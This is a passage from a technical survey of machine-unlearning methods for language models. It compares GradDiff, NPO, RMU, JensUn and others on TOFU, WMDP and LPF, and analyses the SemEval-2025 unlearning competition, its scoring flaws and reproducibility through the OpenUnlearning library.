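Lee, Kim and Jo look inside the model with a test that doesn't depend on how well it writes. They copy the activations of one layer from the unlearned model into the original model, then measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. They do the same with activations from a retrained model. For layer $l$, the share of knowledge erased is

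$$E_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{retrained}}}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where $\Delta_l$ is the fall in log-probability. If the original model can still read the answer from the copied activations, the fall is small and so is $E_l$. The overall depth score averages $E_l$ over the layers that hold the knowledge, with more weight on those that hold more of it.

In one example, an IdkDPO model had supposedly forgotten that an author writes historical fiction. In the twelfth layer, the fall was 0.088 for the unlearned model and 0.838 for the retrained one, so only about a tenth of the knowledge in that layer had been removed. The depth score for the whole example was 0.21, whereas a simpler probe, which converts each layer's activations directly into words, gave an erasure score of 0.80. IdkDPO had apparently made the simpler probe overestimate the erasure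 by changing the form of the knowledge without removing it.

The team scored the best version of each of eight methods on TOFU. The depth scores were 0.87 for UNDIAL, 0.82 for AltPO, 0.74 for SimNPO, 0.69 for IdkDPO, 0.67 for RMU, 0.62 for NPO, 0.52 for GradDiff and 0.25 for IdkNLL. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models with the knowledge from models without it, so only UNDIAL and AltPO pass. However, UNDIAL is near the bottom of the team's overall ranking because it does very badly on membership inference. In another IdkNLL model, which was taught to say "I don't know", erasure reached 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but stayed below 0.05 on names, titles and everything else, so nearly all the facts were still in place.

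These scores also depend on which version of a method the team reports. Adding depth to the privacy score moves SimNPO ahead of NPO. But when the team also used the new score to choose the versions, NPO's best version had a depth of about 0.82, higher than SimNPO's score in the first comparison. Because the score is limited to 1, it also doesn't distinguish over-forgetting from a perfect match with the retrained model.

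### Methods that do well on several tests

No method ranks near the top on every kind of test while keeping the model usable. TAR, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM do well across Fan and colleagues' tests, but models trained with TAR write poorly, and the evidence for the other two has the weaknesses described above.

RMU is the strongest choice for removing hazardous knowledge if the model will face only quantization and unrelated fine-tuning. Among the methods in Che and colleagues' study that kept reasonable fluency, RMU also had the least knowledge recovered by tampering, though this was still 70% of what it had removed. It is weaker against prompts, and relearning reversed it almost completely on TOFU. For facts about individuals, SimNPO has the most consistent record, with good results against relearning in two studies and the third-highest depth score. Its resistance to quantization is less clear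 because Fan and colleagues' precision tests covered only NPO and RMU.

The choice of method also depends on who can access the weights. A company that keeps the model on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning mainly has to defend against prompts that recover the knowledge. RR suits that case because it had the best balance of forgetting and utility in Che and colleagues' study, and their prompts barely changed its results. Once the weights are public, anyone can make the model relearn the material, and none of the methods that kept the model fluent prevented that.

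## New methods against well-tuned simple baselines

PINT, JensUn and UNLEARN all came first in tests that their inventors ran, as new methods nearly always do in the papers that introduce them. Sceptics think much of the gain would disappear if the inventors tuned older methods as carefully as their own. These older methods are mainly GradAscent, GradDiff and GradAscent with a drift penalty, which use only standard training losses.

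### A contest on image models

The dispute is older than most unlearning methods for language models. In autumn 2023, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS held an unlearning contest using an image model that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Over eleven weeks, 1,121 teams wrote programs to make the model forget roughly 2% of its training data in about a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

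The organizers scored forgetting one photograph at a time. They ran each program many times, trained many models without the forget set, and looked at the probability that each model gave to the correct age group. They then searched for the simple rule that best separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones. From the rule's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) they calculated

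$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\; \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

with $\delta$ a small constant. A rule that errs 20% of the time in both directions gives about 1.4, and a rule no better than guessing gives about 0. Every further 0.5 halved the points for that photograph. The final score multiplied the average points by the model's accuracy on retained and new photographs, relative to a retrained model.

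Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, compared seven of the top entries with existing methods, including NegGrad+, the counterpart of GradDiff for classifiers. Several entries beat the existing methods. But the teams had developed their programs against this score, while the inventors of the older methods may have had other goals. The organizers therefore tested all the methods on a second dataset, once with the old settings and once after trying three values for each of three settings. Only some of the top entries kept their lead. Random Label, an older method that trains the model on random labels for the forget set, beat some of the top entries. Part of the apparent progress thus depended on the dataset the teams had tuned for, and Triantafillou and colleagues warn that more tuning could change the order again.

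### Simple methods after tuning

For language models, the sceptics' best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues. They tuned six methods on TOFU, then mixed each unlearned model with the original to equalise retention. They compared the methods across two models, three forget-set sizes and two wordings of the answers, which gave 12 comparisons. GradDiff had the lowest extraction strength on the forget set in five comparisons, GradAscent in three, GradAscent with a drift penalty in two and NPO in two. RMU and refusal training did not have the lowest in any. The next table averages the published scores over the three forget-set sizes, and lower scores are better.

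| | Llama-2-7B, original wording | Llama-2-7B, paraphrased | Phi-1.5, original wording | Phi-1.5, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAscent | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GradDiff | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| GradAscent, drift penalty | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Refusal training | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

NPO does better here than its two wins suggest. It has the best average on Phi-1.5 with the original wording, but a simple method leads in the other three columns.

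The factor that NPO uses to slow its updates may limit how much it forgets. When Wang and colleagues tracked this factor on Llama-2-7B, it fell almost to zero soon after the first of five passes through the data, and forgetting stopped. With GradAscent, by contrast, extraction strength quickly reached zero, but the loss kept rising. A well-chosen retain loss limits the resulting damage without stopping forgetting as early as NPO does.

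Ordinary training choices could matter more than the choice between two methods. On the task that removes 10 authors from Llama-2-7B, the drift-penalty method scored 0.095 with the original wording and NPO scored 0.110. Adjusting when to stop training lowered the drift-penalty score to 0.023, and retention rose from 0.72 to 0.79. The reduction in score is almost five times the gap between the two methods. However, the team tried such refinements only on the drift-penalty method, so NPO might have gained as much.

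The tuning also favoured the simple methods. Wang and colleagues tried eight retain weights for GradDiff and for the drift-penalty method, but RMU's retain loss had a fixed weight and refusal training had no retain loss. They also used the same learning rate for every method on a given model. The results are therefore better evidence against NPO's supposed advantage than against RMU.

Chew and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, "Simple methods win," after tuning nine methods separately for models that take images. GradDiff came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen, behind SCRUB. SCRUB, a 2023 method, pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. MANU, a 2025 pruning method that had beaten GradDiff on an earlier benchmark, came sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen. Tuning may not be the only reason MANU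 ranked lower, because the new benchmark also uses real concepts and unseen photographs. The table averages the six published scores for each group.

| | LLaVA: forgotten | LLaVA: retained | Qwen: forgotten | Qwen: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6 | 56.8 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| GradDiff | 1.7 | 62.6 | 7.6 | 61.2 |
| SCRUB | 36.6 | 67.8 | 16.4 | 75.4 |
| KL Min | 23.6 | 57.6 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
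| RMU | 33.3 | 51.2 | 38.0 | 69.4 |
| MANU | 42.0 | 46.2 | 33.8 | 55.4 |
| NPO | 44.1 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 34.5 |

GradDiff scores higher than the original LLaVA model on retained concepts because the method also trains on them. With each score capped at the original model's, GradDiff keeps 90% of the original performance on retained concepts for LLaVA and 80% for Qwen, while SCRUB keeps 99% for both. GradDiff's two ranks stay the same under the cap, but its loss of performance is clearer. The loss is largest for recognizing retained concepts in photographs, where accuracy falls from 72% to 48% on LLaVA and from 87% to 57% on Qwen.

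GradDiff's lead over RMU also depends on including questions without pictures. On Qwen, RMU cut multiple-choice accuracy on photographs of forgotten concepts to 2.5%, but accuracy was still 83.9% when the question named the concept in words. RMU had broken the link between the picture and the knowledge but not removed the knowledge itself. On image questions alone, RMU leads on Qwen, with a gap of 63 points between retained and forgotten scores, compared with 51 for GradDiff.

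The retain loss may explain more of GradDiff's success than its forget loss does. GradAscent and NPO ranked in the bottom two on both models. GradAscent had no retain loss in these runs, and the description of NPO doesn't include one.

### The case for JensUn

Singh and colleagues have some of the best evidence that a new loss can achieve something that tuning an old one does not. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". It measures the distance between the model's prediction $P$ and the target $Q$ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

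$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which ordinary refusal training minimizes. If the model gives the target token a probability $q$, the total size of the gradient on the logits is

$$g_{\text{KL}} = 2(1-q), \qquad g_{\text{JSD}} = q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

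A refusal is improbable at the start of training. If its probability is $q = 0.01$, the gradient is 1.98 for ordinary refusal training and about 0.05 for JensUn. The retain loss has no gradient yet because the model still matches the original, so a large first update can do damage that later training doesn't repair. JensUn's smaller gradient makes the first updates gentler. JensUn also uses the same divergence for its retain and forget losses, and in the team's experiments the gradients of the two losses stayed close in size during training.

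On LPF, the set of lesser-known historical facts, the team also tested a version of JensUn that uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence throughout. It left 1% of the target facts, compared with none for JensUn, but its answers to general prompts were worse. They scored 0.36 for quality, compared with 0.48 for JensUn, where 0.50 means as good as the original model's answers. The team tried only two learning rates for this version, and one left 66% of the facts while the other left 1%, so a rate in between might have preserved more quality.

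The tuning protocol was not obviously tilted towards JensUn. It had two learning rates on LPF, as did GradDiff and SimNPO, while NPO had three and RMU five. The team then varied the retain weight for four methods:

| | Retain weights | Target facts still known (%) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 0.5 to 5 | 0 to 48 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| RMU | 0.5 to 1.2 | 18 to 25 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| GradDiff | 0.5 to 0.98 | 0 to 67 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
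| SimNPO | 0.5 to 1.1 | 25 to 33 | 0.06 to 0.12 |

GradDiff's answer quality did not come close to JensUn's at any retain weight tested. This is good evidence against the claim that tuning would close the gap, although the team did not vary other settings, including NPO's $\beta$ and the layer that RMU changes.

JensUn's advantage over GradDiff is much smaller on factual questions. In the longer LPF runs, both methods removed every target fact and then answered about half of the related questions that they had not trained on (50.4% for JensUn, 48.8% for GradDiff). On RWKU, the reported GradDiff model kept far more of the target facts than the JensUn model, but this gap depends on which versions the team chose. At the highest learning rate tested for each method, the averages over direct and fill-in-the-blank questions nearly match:

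| | Target facts known (%) | Retained facts known (%) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.8 | 60.2 | 37.6 |
| GradDiff | 5.7 | 31.1 | 4.8 |
| JensUn | 5.5 | 32.2 | 36.6 |

JensUn kept nearly all of the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while GradDiff lost most of it. So on both benchmarks, JensUn's gain is mainly in general abilities.

The comparison with NPO and SimNPO on RWKU is weaker because, for both methods, the team chose the highest learning rate it had tried, and forgetting was still improving there. As the rate rose, NPO's remaining knowledge on direct questions fell from 72.5% to 66.4% and then to 50.4%. On LPF with Phi-3, NPO left 1% of the facts in the model and JensUn left 3%, but the model's answers were much worse after NPO.

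JensUn also resists recovery better than GradDiff and RMU. Singh and colleagues ran 400 unlearning steps and then trained the models on unrelated facts. The share of target facts the models answered correctly rose from 1% to 48% for GradDiff, from 11% to 14% for RMU and from 1% to 3% for JensUn. Training on the retain set brought GradDiff to 53%, RMU to 23% and JensUn to 3%. With only 200 unlearning steps, JensUn reached 23% after training on the retain set, about the same as RMU, so its robustness depends on how long the unlearning runs. Peleg and colleagues later found that its answers on forgotten topics are often gibberish.

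### Who runs the comparison

In two comparisons, researchers with a stake in one method ranked someone else's first. Two OpenUnlearning researchers had helped develop AltPO, yet their main TOFU ranking puts SimNPO first and AltPO in a near tie for fourth. Fan led the work on SimNPO, but the WMDP comparison by Fan and colleagues ranks RMU first.

This is mild evidence against bias, but two cases can't establish much. Each team's own method still did well in some comparisons. AltPO comes second on TOFU when privacy is left out, and SimNPO is the best likelihood-reducing method on WMDP. Researchers also know their own methods best, which can help those methods even if everyone acts in good faith. For example, Singh and colleagues report that they could not make NPO+SAM work on LPF after trying five retain weights, but its inventors might have known what else to change.

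Selective publication, rather than unfair tuning, could also explain a long run of first places in method papers. If a new method and four rivals are equally good, the new one will come first in about a fifth of experiments by chance. If researchers write up only those experiments, the new method will win in every published table, even though nobody neglected the baselines. Researchers comparing existing methods don't need a particular one to win, but they have an incentive to overturn earlier rankings, because doing so attracts more interest to their benchmark.

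The timing of the finding about JensUn's gibberish is also informative, because some of the method's inventors helped publish it in the paper that introduced JensUn's successor, JensUn++.

Tests by other teams are more informative than the authors' affiliations. Several unrelated teams found that RMU brings WMDP accuracy close to chance and lowers MMLU scores only slightly. MANU did not keep its lead over GradDiff in Chew and colleagues' tests. JensUn's results on LPF and RWKU still need independent testing.

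### Where simple methods remain competitive

On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, GradDiff and GradAscent with a drift penalty can compete with NPO if the model has to keep about 90% of its extraction strength on retained authors. On Phi-1.5, where the model had to keep 95%, GradDiff works best on paraphrased answers but poorly on the original wording. Both requirements cover only how well the model recites retained answers, so meeting them is little evidence that it kept its other abilities.

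For real concepts in image models, GradDiff is competitive if a developer can accept losing 10% to 20% of the performance on retained concepts, but not if the model must keep at least 95% of it. Under that stricter requirement, among the reported versions, KL Min produces the most forgetting on LLaVA and SCRUB produces the most on Qwen, so older methods still perform best on both models.

For facts about history and famous people, GradDiff matches JensUn only if the floor is limited to related facts and multiple-choice knowledge. If answer quality must also stay above 0.40, no GradDiff version in the LPF sweep qualifies. Some RMU versions do, but they leave at least 18% of the target facts in the model.

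Simple methods are weakest on hazardous knowledge. In Che and colleagues' study, GradDiff reduced the model's accuracy on WMDP to chance but left it almost unable to hold a conversation, so GradDiff fails any reasonable utility floor that includes written answers. Simple methods do better at stopping a model from reciting news articles. In Shkabrii and colleagues' runs, tuned GradAscent was good enough for an 80% utility floor, but a 90% floor would require PINT.

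## The SemEval-2025 competition

In a competition, each team tunes its own method and the organizers run the final test, so neglected baselines are less of a problem than in method papers. SemEval, a yearly set of shared tasks in language processing, held one on unlearning that ended in January 2025. The organizers' paper, *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), reports more than 100 submissions from 26 teams.

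### Data and rules

Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *LUME*, describe the data, which cover three kinds of content:

- Creative texts: 393 stories by a language model, in genres such as fantasy and romance. The competition calls them "long form", but they run to only 150–200 words.
- Personal data: 405 short biographies of invented people, with their birthdays, phone numbers, email and home addresses, and US Social Security numbers from a range that no real person can have.
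- Real documents: 589 Wikipedia biographies from the training data of OLMo, an open model.

About half of each of the three kinds of content belongs to the forget set and half to the retain set. The organizers fine-tuned OLMo models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters until the models had memorized all of it. They ask a model to complete each document from a point in its second half and score the completion by word overlap. They also ask it questions and score the answers by exact match. Running both tests on each kind of content in both sets gives 12 scores.

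Teams developed their programs on a public part of the data, and the organizers then ran the programs on hidden forget and retain sets. They asked for code because a team with access to the hidden data could have trained the released OLMo model on the retain set alone and submitted the result. Each program had one hour on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, a little longer than GradDiff needed for ten passes through the data. The rules that SemEval (2024) published define the final score as

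$$S = \frac{T + M + U}{3}, \qquad M = 1 - 2\,\lvert \text{AUC} - 0.5 \rvert$$

The task score $T$ is the harmonic mean of the 12 scores, with each forget-set score subtracted from 1. The membership score $M$ depends on how well a model's loss separates forget-set Wikipedia biographies from similar ones it wasn't trained on, so it doesn't cover the stories or the personal data. $U$ is accuracy on MMLU. To be eligible for an award, a 7B entry needed an MMLU accuracy above 0.371, which is 75% of the original model's 0.495. The 1B model had no minimum because its accuracy was close to chance before unlearning. Dorna and colleagues later combined the same three kinds of score on TOFU, but took their harmonic mean.

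### The leading systems

These are the 7B results for the five best eligible entries, two disqualified ones, and two methods that the organizers ran themselves with fixed settings:

| | Task | Membership | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
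| iShumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0.000 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| Cyber for AI (disqualified) | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.229 | 0.409 |
| GradDiff | 0.000 | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.243 |
| NPO | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |

The winning system uses the ordinary GradDiff loss with a different training schedule. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) splits the forget set into chunks of 32 examples and trains with LoRA on one chunk at a time, making five passes through each. Every step combines one forget-set example with seven from the retain set, one per GPU. The organizers' own GradDiff run had a task score of zero, so the improvement must come from the schedule, the larger share of retain data, LoRA, or a combination of these. This supports the sceptics' view that careful training can matter more than a new loss.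 The system also won on the 1B model, with 0.688.

The 7B entry's high membership score depended on stopping at the right time. In the team's own tests, the attack's AUC was 0.94 after four passes per chunk and 0.29 after seven, giving membership scores of 0.12 and 0.58. With a membership score of 0.12 and the other two parts unchanged, the entry's final score would have been 0.46, enough for only third place.

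Xu and colleagues, who entered as ZJUKLAB, tried to balance two errors. They trained two models with NPO, ordinary retain training and a drift penalty, but with different settings, so that one over-forgot and the other under-forgot. They then merged the two sets of weight changes in three steps:

1. They kept the largest 80% of the changes in each model.
2. For each weight, they chose the direction with the stronger overall support.
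3. They averaged the changes that agreed with that direction.

On the public data, the merged model had a final score of 0.806, compared with 0.481 and 0.504 for the two models separately. Plain averaging gave only 0.244, so the result depended heavily on the merging method.

On the hidden data, the score dropped to 0.487. An entry with perfect task and membership scores and the original model's MMLU accuracy would have scored 0.832. ZJUKLAB's losses relative to that were

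$$\underbrace{\frac{1-0.944}{3}}_{\text{task: }0.019} + \underbrace{\frac{1-0.048}{3}}_{\text{membership: }0.317} + \underbrace{\frac{0.495-0.471}{3}}_{\text{MMLU: }0.008} = 0.344$$

Membership inference accounts for 92% of the loss. With the winner's membership score, ZJUKLAB would have reached 0.754 and come first.

The organizers suggest that the unlearned information was still partly in the model. But a membership score of 0.048 could come from an AUC of either 0.976 (under-forgetting) or 0.024 (over-forgetting). Over-forgetting seems more likely, because the team's over-forgetting model had almost the same membership score on the public data (0.045) and a similar task score.

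The task score and MMLU barely changed between the public and hidden data, but the membership score fell from 0.997 to 0.048. Xu and colleagues suspect a difference between the datasets. Another possible reason is that they chose the merging method and its settings on the public data, and a balance between two opposite errors may not hold on other data. An ordinary method paper might have reported only the public-data score of 0.806.

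Third-place YNU trained its model on random answers to the forget set, then alternated between gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. The organizers seem to have swapped YNU's and ZJUKLAB's results in their breakdown by content. The 12 scores listed for ZJUKLAB have a harmonic mean of 0.834, which is YNU's task score, and those listed for YNU have a harmonic mean of 0.944. If the rows are switched back, ZJUKLAB's model still answered about 97% or more of the retain-set questions on each kind of content, while YNU's answered between 53% and 80%.

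Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used adaptive RMU and came fourth with both model sizes. Their 7B model kept more of its MMLU accuracy than the other four leading entries. It gave no correct answers about the invented people in the forget set, but it also answered only 17% of questions about the people in the retain set. RMU had the same problem in the bioS test.

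### The entry that beat the winner

SHA256 had a higher final score than AILS-NTUA, but its MMLU accuracy was below the floor. Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, first looked for the layers that store the facts. They added noise to the person's name in a question, which made the model answer wrongly. They then restored the original activations one position and layer at a time to see which restorations brought back the right answer. The earliest layers, 0 to 5, mattered most. They trained only those layers, using a form of GradDiff that gives the retain loss more weight when it rises.

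The 7B model reached a task score of 0.964, but its MMLU accuracy fell by 46%, from 0.509 in the team's measurement to 0.275, a loss of about 90% of its accuracy above chance. Under the formula, a drop from the original model's 0.495 to the 0.25 expected from guessing lowers the final score by only 0.08, so the eligibility rule decided first place.

Agrawal and Huang think their method overfitted to the hidden data, which they say was about twice the size of the public release. That size is doubtful because LUME has 4,394 examples and the teams received 2,780 of them, which leaves about 1,600 unless the hidden sets also included public examples. The team's own tests had already shown a trade-off, since eight passes on the same layers gave a task score of 0.775 but lowered MMLU accuracy to 0.410.

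On the 1B model, SHA256 came second with a score of 0.652. Agrawal and Huang report that the model kept 88% of its MMLU accuracy after unlearning, but the drop from about 0.27 to 0.243 left it no better than guessing.

### How a ruined model can score well

An unchanged model scores 0.165. It recites the whole forget set and the attack identifies every member, so all its points come from MMLU. A model that has lost all its abilities can score about 0.42. It also gets zero for the task, since it fails on the retain set, but its membership score is close to 1 because the attack fails too. Cyber for AI's entry fits this pattern. Its score of 0.409 would have put it sixth, ahead of Mr. Snuffleupagus, if there had been no floor.

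The 1B ranking had no accuracy floor, which let eight entries with a task score of zero and a membership score above 0.8 finish between sixth and fifteenth. Seven of them ranked above APT, which had a task score of 0.837 but no points for membership. The 7B floor of 0.371 is still lenient, because a model that just meets it has lost half of its accuracy above chance.

Sun and Li (2025), in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, faced this problem during development. Their forget loss is $1/L$, where $L$ is the ordinary loss on the forget set. It approaches zero as the text becomes improbable, so it can't fall without limit as GradAscent's loss does. In their 1B tests, versions without retain training scored up to 0.550, with an MMLU accuracy of 0.229. They rejected these in favour of a version that scored 0.421 but kept more of its general ability.

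### Participants' criticism of the metrics

Xu and colleagues argue that word overlap and membership inference are not enough to show that unlearning succeeded. They wrote 50 common-knowledge questions, such as one about the capital of France, that followed the same patterns as the forget-set questions. Their merged model scored 0.35 on these, compared with 0.88 for a baseline model, but it still had an MMLU accuracy of 0.480. Like ZJUKLAB's system, which produced strings of sixes, the winning system repeated digits, giving "252525252525..." as one person's birth date. The competition had no fluency test to catch such answers.

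Xu and colleagues blame training that repeatedly pushes the model away from the forget-set text without showing it a better answer. They suggest adding positive examples or using reinforcement learning.

The task score also penalizes a model for behaving like one that never saw the forget set. The organizers had no such model to compare against because they considered full retraining too expensive, but Premptis and colleagues approximated one by training the released OLMo model on retain data only. This model still scored 0.59 for word overlap when completing forget-set biographies of invented people, and it answered 19% of the questions about them. One in five of those questions asks for an email address, and every address is the person's first and last names followed by "@me.com", so the model could probably infer the addresses from the retain set.

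Even if this reference model had scored perfectly on the retain set, its task score would have been about 0.85. ZJUKLAB (0.944) and SHA256 (0.964) both scored higher, so the formula rewards over-forgetting. The comparison is approximate because the reference scores come from the public data and the released OLMo model had already been trained on the Wikipedia biographies.

### What the common rules control

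Every entry started from the same model and had the same hidden data, hardware, time limit and scoring. The leaderboard also includes failures, including three entries that scored exactly the same as an unchanged model. Separate papers rarely share test conditions, and they rarely report failures, so a reader can't tell how many failed attempts preceded a published success.

The rules did not equalize the teams' preparation. Sun and Li ran out of computing time and submitted a combination that scored 0.127 in their 1B tests, well below the 0.421 of their best version, so their fifth place is weak evidence about the loss they invented. Several teams had no machine with more than one GPU, and the organizers had to modify almost every program to make it run. Atyaephyra's 7B entry, which used NPO with a drift penalty, stopped early because of a bug and came eighth. After a correction, the method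 came third on the 1B model.

It is also unclear how many submissions each team could make. According to the competition's website, the limit was one, but according to the organizers' report, it was five, with the best one counting. If the organizers chose the best one by its score on the hidden data, teams with more submissions had more chances of getting a lucky score. The leaderboard gives one result per entry, without repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between two entries is due to chance. None of the scores measures robustness to relearning or quantization.

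The entries also differ in too many ways for us to rank the underlying methods. The winner changed the schedule, the data mixture and the trainable weights together, and ZJUKLAB combined three losses with model merging. A comparison of losses would have to keep everything else the same.

A common formula doesn't settle which entry is best, either. With a harmonic mean of the three parts, AILS-NTUA would still win with 0.65, and SHA256 would lose with 0.52 even without a floor. Mr. Snuffleupagus would be the second-best eligible entry at 0.35, and ZJUKLAB would drop to 0.12. With an ordinary average of only the task score and MMLU, ZJUKLAB would win with 0.71, ahead of AILS-NTUA and YNU, tied at 0.64. AILS-NTUA's victory therefore depends on the membership score, which changed greatly within three passes of training in AILS-NTUA's own tests.

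## Shared code and reproducibility

The SemEval organizers ran every entry themselves, so they could keep the data, hardware and scoring the same. In ordinary method papers, researchers write or adapt their own versions of the older methods, and those versions can differ in ways that a results table doesn't show.

### One name, different programs

When Dorna and colleagues built OpenUnlearning, they found many differences between the existing implementations for TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. NPO had separate versions for TOFU and MUSE, RMU was implemented only for WMDP, and nobody had implemented UNDIAL for any of the three benchmarks. The metrics also differed. MUSE included membership inference, which TOFU lacked, and only WMDP came with a standard set of general-ability exams.

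Fan and colleagues list the benchmarks that the original papers used to test twelve unlearning methods. Seven of the methods were tested on WMDP, and only SimNPO was tested on all three of TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. The NPO paper used TOFU and the RMU paper used WMDP, so the two papers share no benchmark on which to compare the methods.

Even the formula for a single method can differ between sources. OpenUnlearning's version of SimNPO subtracts a constant $\delta$ inside the logistic function, so the updates start to shrink later, while Fan and colleagues give the loss without this constant. OpenUnlearning's NPO includes ordinary training on the retain set, whereas Yang and colleagues ran two versions of NPO, one with no retain loss and one with a drift penalty.

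A printed formula can also be wrong. In an early version of the OpenUnlearning paper, the losses for IdkDPO and AltPO have a minus sign in front of both terms. This is presumably a misprint, since the preferred answer's term needs a plus sign. Anyone who implemented the losses as printed would make the preferred answer less probable along with the true one. Running the released code avoids this problem.

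Teams disagree about which methods can run on WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* calls DPO, IDK and FLAT inapplicable there because they need questions and answers, and WMDP's forget set is plain text. Yet Fan and colleagues report WMDP results for IdkDPO and IDK+AP, and Yang and colleagues do so for FLAT. Teams that run these methods on WMDP have to decide how to attach a refusal to a biology paper, and that decision becomes part of the method being tested.

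### NPO on hazardous biology: 28% or 63%

Published results for NPO on WMDP's biology questions seem to conflict. NPO brought accuracy close to chance in Fan and colleagues' study but barely changed it in Yang and colleagues'. The two runs had little in common, however:

| | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B |
| Biology accuracy after NPO | 28% | 62.7% |
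| MMLU after NPO | 46% | 56.9% |
| Retain data | Wikitext | none |
| Training length | 125 steps | 3 passes |

Yang and colleagues also trained only the layers that RMU changes and cut each biology text to its first 512 tokens. Adding a drift penalty left accuracy at 63.2%, and a retain loss normally reduces forgetting, so the missing retain data can't explain why their model forgot so little.

NPO lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by about one point. It probably lowered Llama's by about 18 points, given that Che and colleagues measured 64% for the original Llama model. These scores suggest that the team testing Llama reported a harsher version of NPO than the team testing Zephyr. Both results could lie on similar trade-off curves.

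Yang and colleagues' other runs show how quickly a method can move along such a curve. SimNPO had lowered accuracy only to 54.1% after one pass through the biology texts. After two passes, accuracy was 27.1%, and MMLU had fallen from 56.1% to 47.4%. FLAT's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 25.6% with one extra pass. Reporting only the one-pass results would have made both methods look weak. The team's GradAscent runs, which reached 24.7%, used a learning rate six times that of the NPO runs. NPO's gradient starts out equal to GradAscent's, so a higher rate might have made NPO forget much more.

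Text length may also have held NPO back. The factor that slows NPO's updates, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, depends on the probability ratio $r$ for the whole text. If training has lowered the probability of each of $n$ tokens by 10%, then $r = 0.9^n$. At Yang and colleagues' setting of $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is

$$\frac{2(0.9^{20})^{0.05}}{1+(0.9^{20})^{0.05}} \approx 0.95 \quad\text{for 20 tokens,}\qquad \frac{2(0.9^{512})^{0.05}}{1+(0.9^{512})^{0.05}} \approx 0.13 \quad\text{for 512.}$$

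The same setting therefore barely slows training on a short TOFU answer but nearly stops it on a long biology passage, although an optimizer that rescales gradients would reduce the effect. SimNPO avoids this problem by dividing by length, which is consistent with its much stronger forgetting at the same learning rate. But long passages would also slow NPO on Llama, so Fan and colleagues' lower result would need another explanation, such as a higher learning rate or more trainable layers.

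The two results are therefore compatible, because the label "NPO on WMDP" doesn't specify the model or the settings. Both teams have released code, so someone could run each model with the other's settings and measure how much of the gap comes from the model.

In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) trained a model to imitate a copy of itself that was prompted to act as if it had unlearned a topic. They used a language model to turn the forget texts for each WMDP subject into 200 questions. They trained the older methods on both the raw texts and the reformatted data, then reported whichever result was better. This favors the older methods, but their scores may come from different forget data than the scores in other papers. All three researchers also worked on CALIBURN, so the two papers are not independent checks on each other.

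### What OpenUnlearning standardizes

OpenUnlearning, which Dorna and colleagues released in March 2025, puts the parts of an unlearning experiment into one code library. To add a method, a researcher writes its loss or training step once and registers it under a name. A separate settings file specifies the model, data, learning rate, number of training passes and metrics. The method can then run on the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks without new code, and other researchers can repeat the experiment from the same settings file.

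By the NeurIPS version of the paper, the library had grown from nine methods to 13 and had 16 evaluation metrics. Outside researchers contributed some of the additions, including more than five methods according to the conference slides. Users can also apply some metrics outside their original benchmarks. For example, PrivLeak now works on TOFU, and extraction strength works on both TOFU and MUSE. The library's stress tests cover relearning, quantization and probing of the model's internal layers.

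The team has also published more than 450 trained models, including those it used to test its metrics. These may be more useful than the code for settling disputes, because anyone can rescore them without retraining, which could change the result.

However, standardization has made some older results harder to use. Users had complained of poor quality and tokenization problems in TOFU's original Phi-1.5 and Llama-2 models, so Dorna and colleagues trained replacements from the Llama 3 family with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They also changed the test questions and the truth ratio. Scores from the new set-up therefore aren't directly comparable with scores from the original one, and Yang and colleagues were still using Phi-1.5 for their TOFU tests in 2026.

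*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar library for models that handle images as well as text, with twelve methods, eight models and five benchmarks. In its comparison of ten methods on one benchmark, GradDiff ties for first with MIP-Editor, a newer method that causes less forgetting but preserves more utility.

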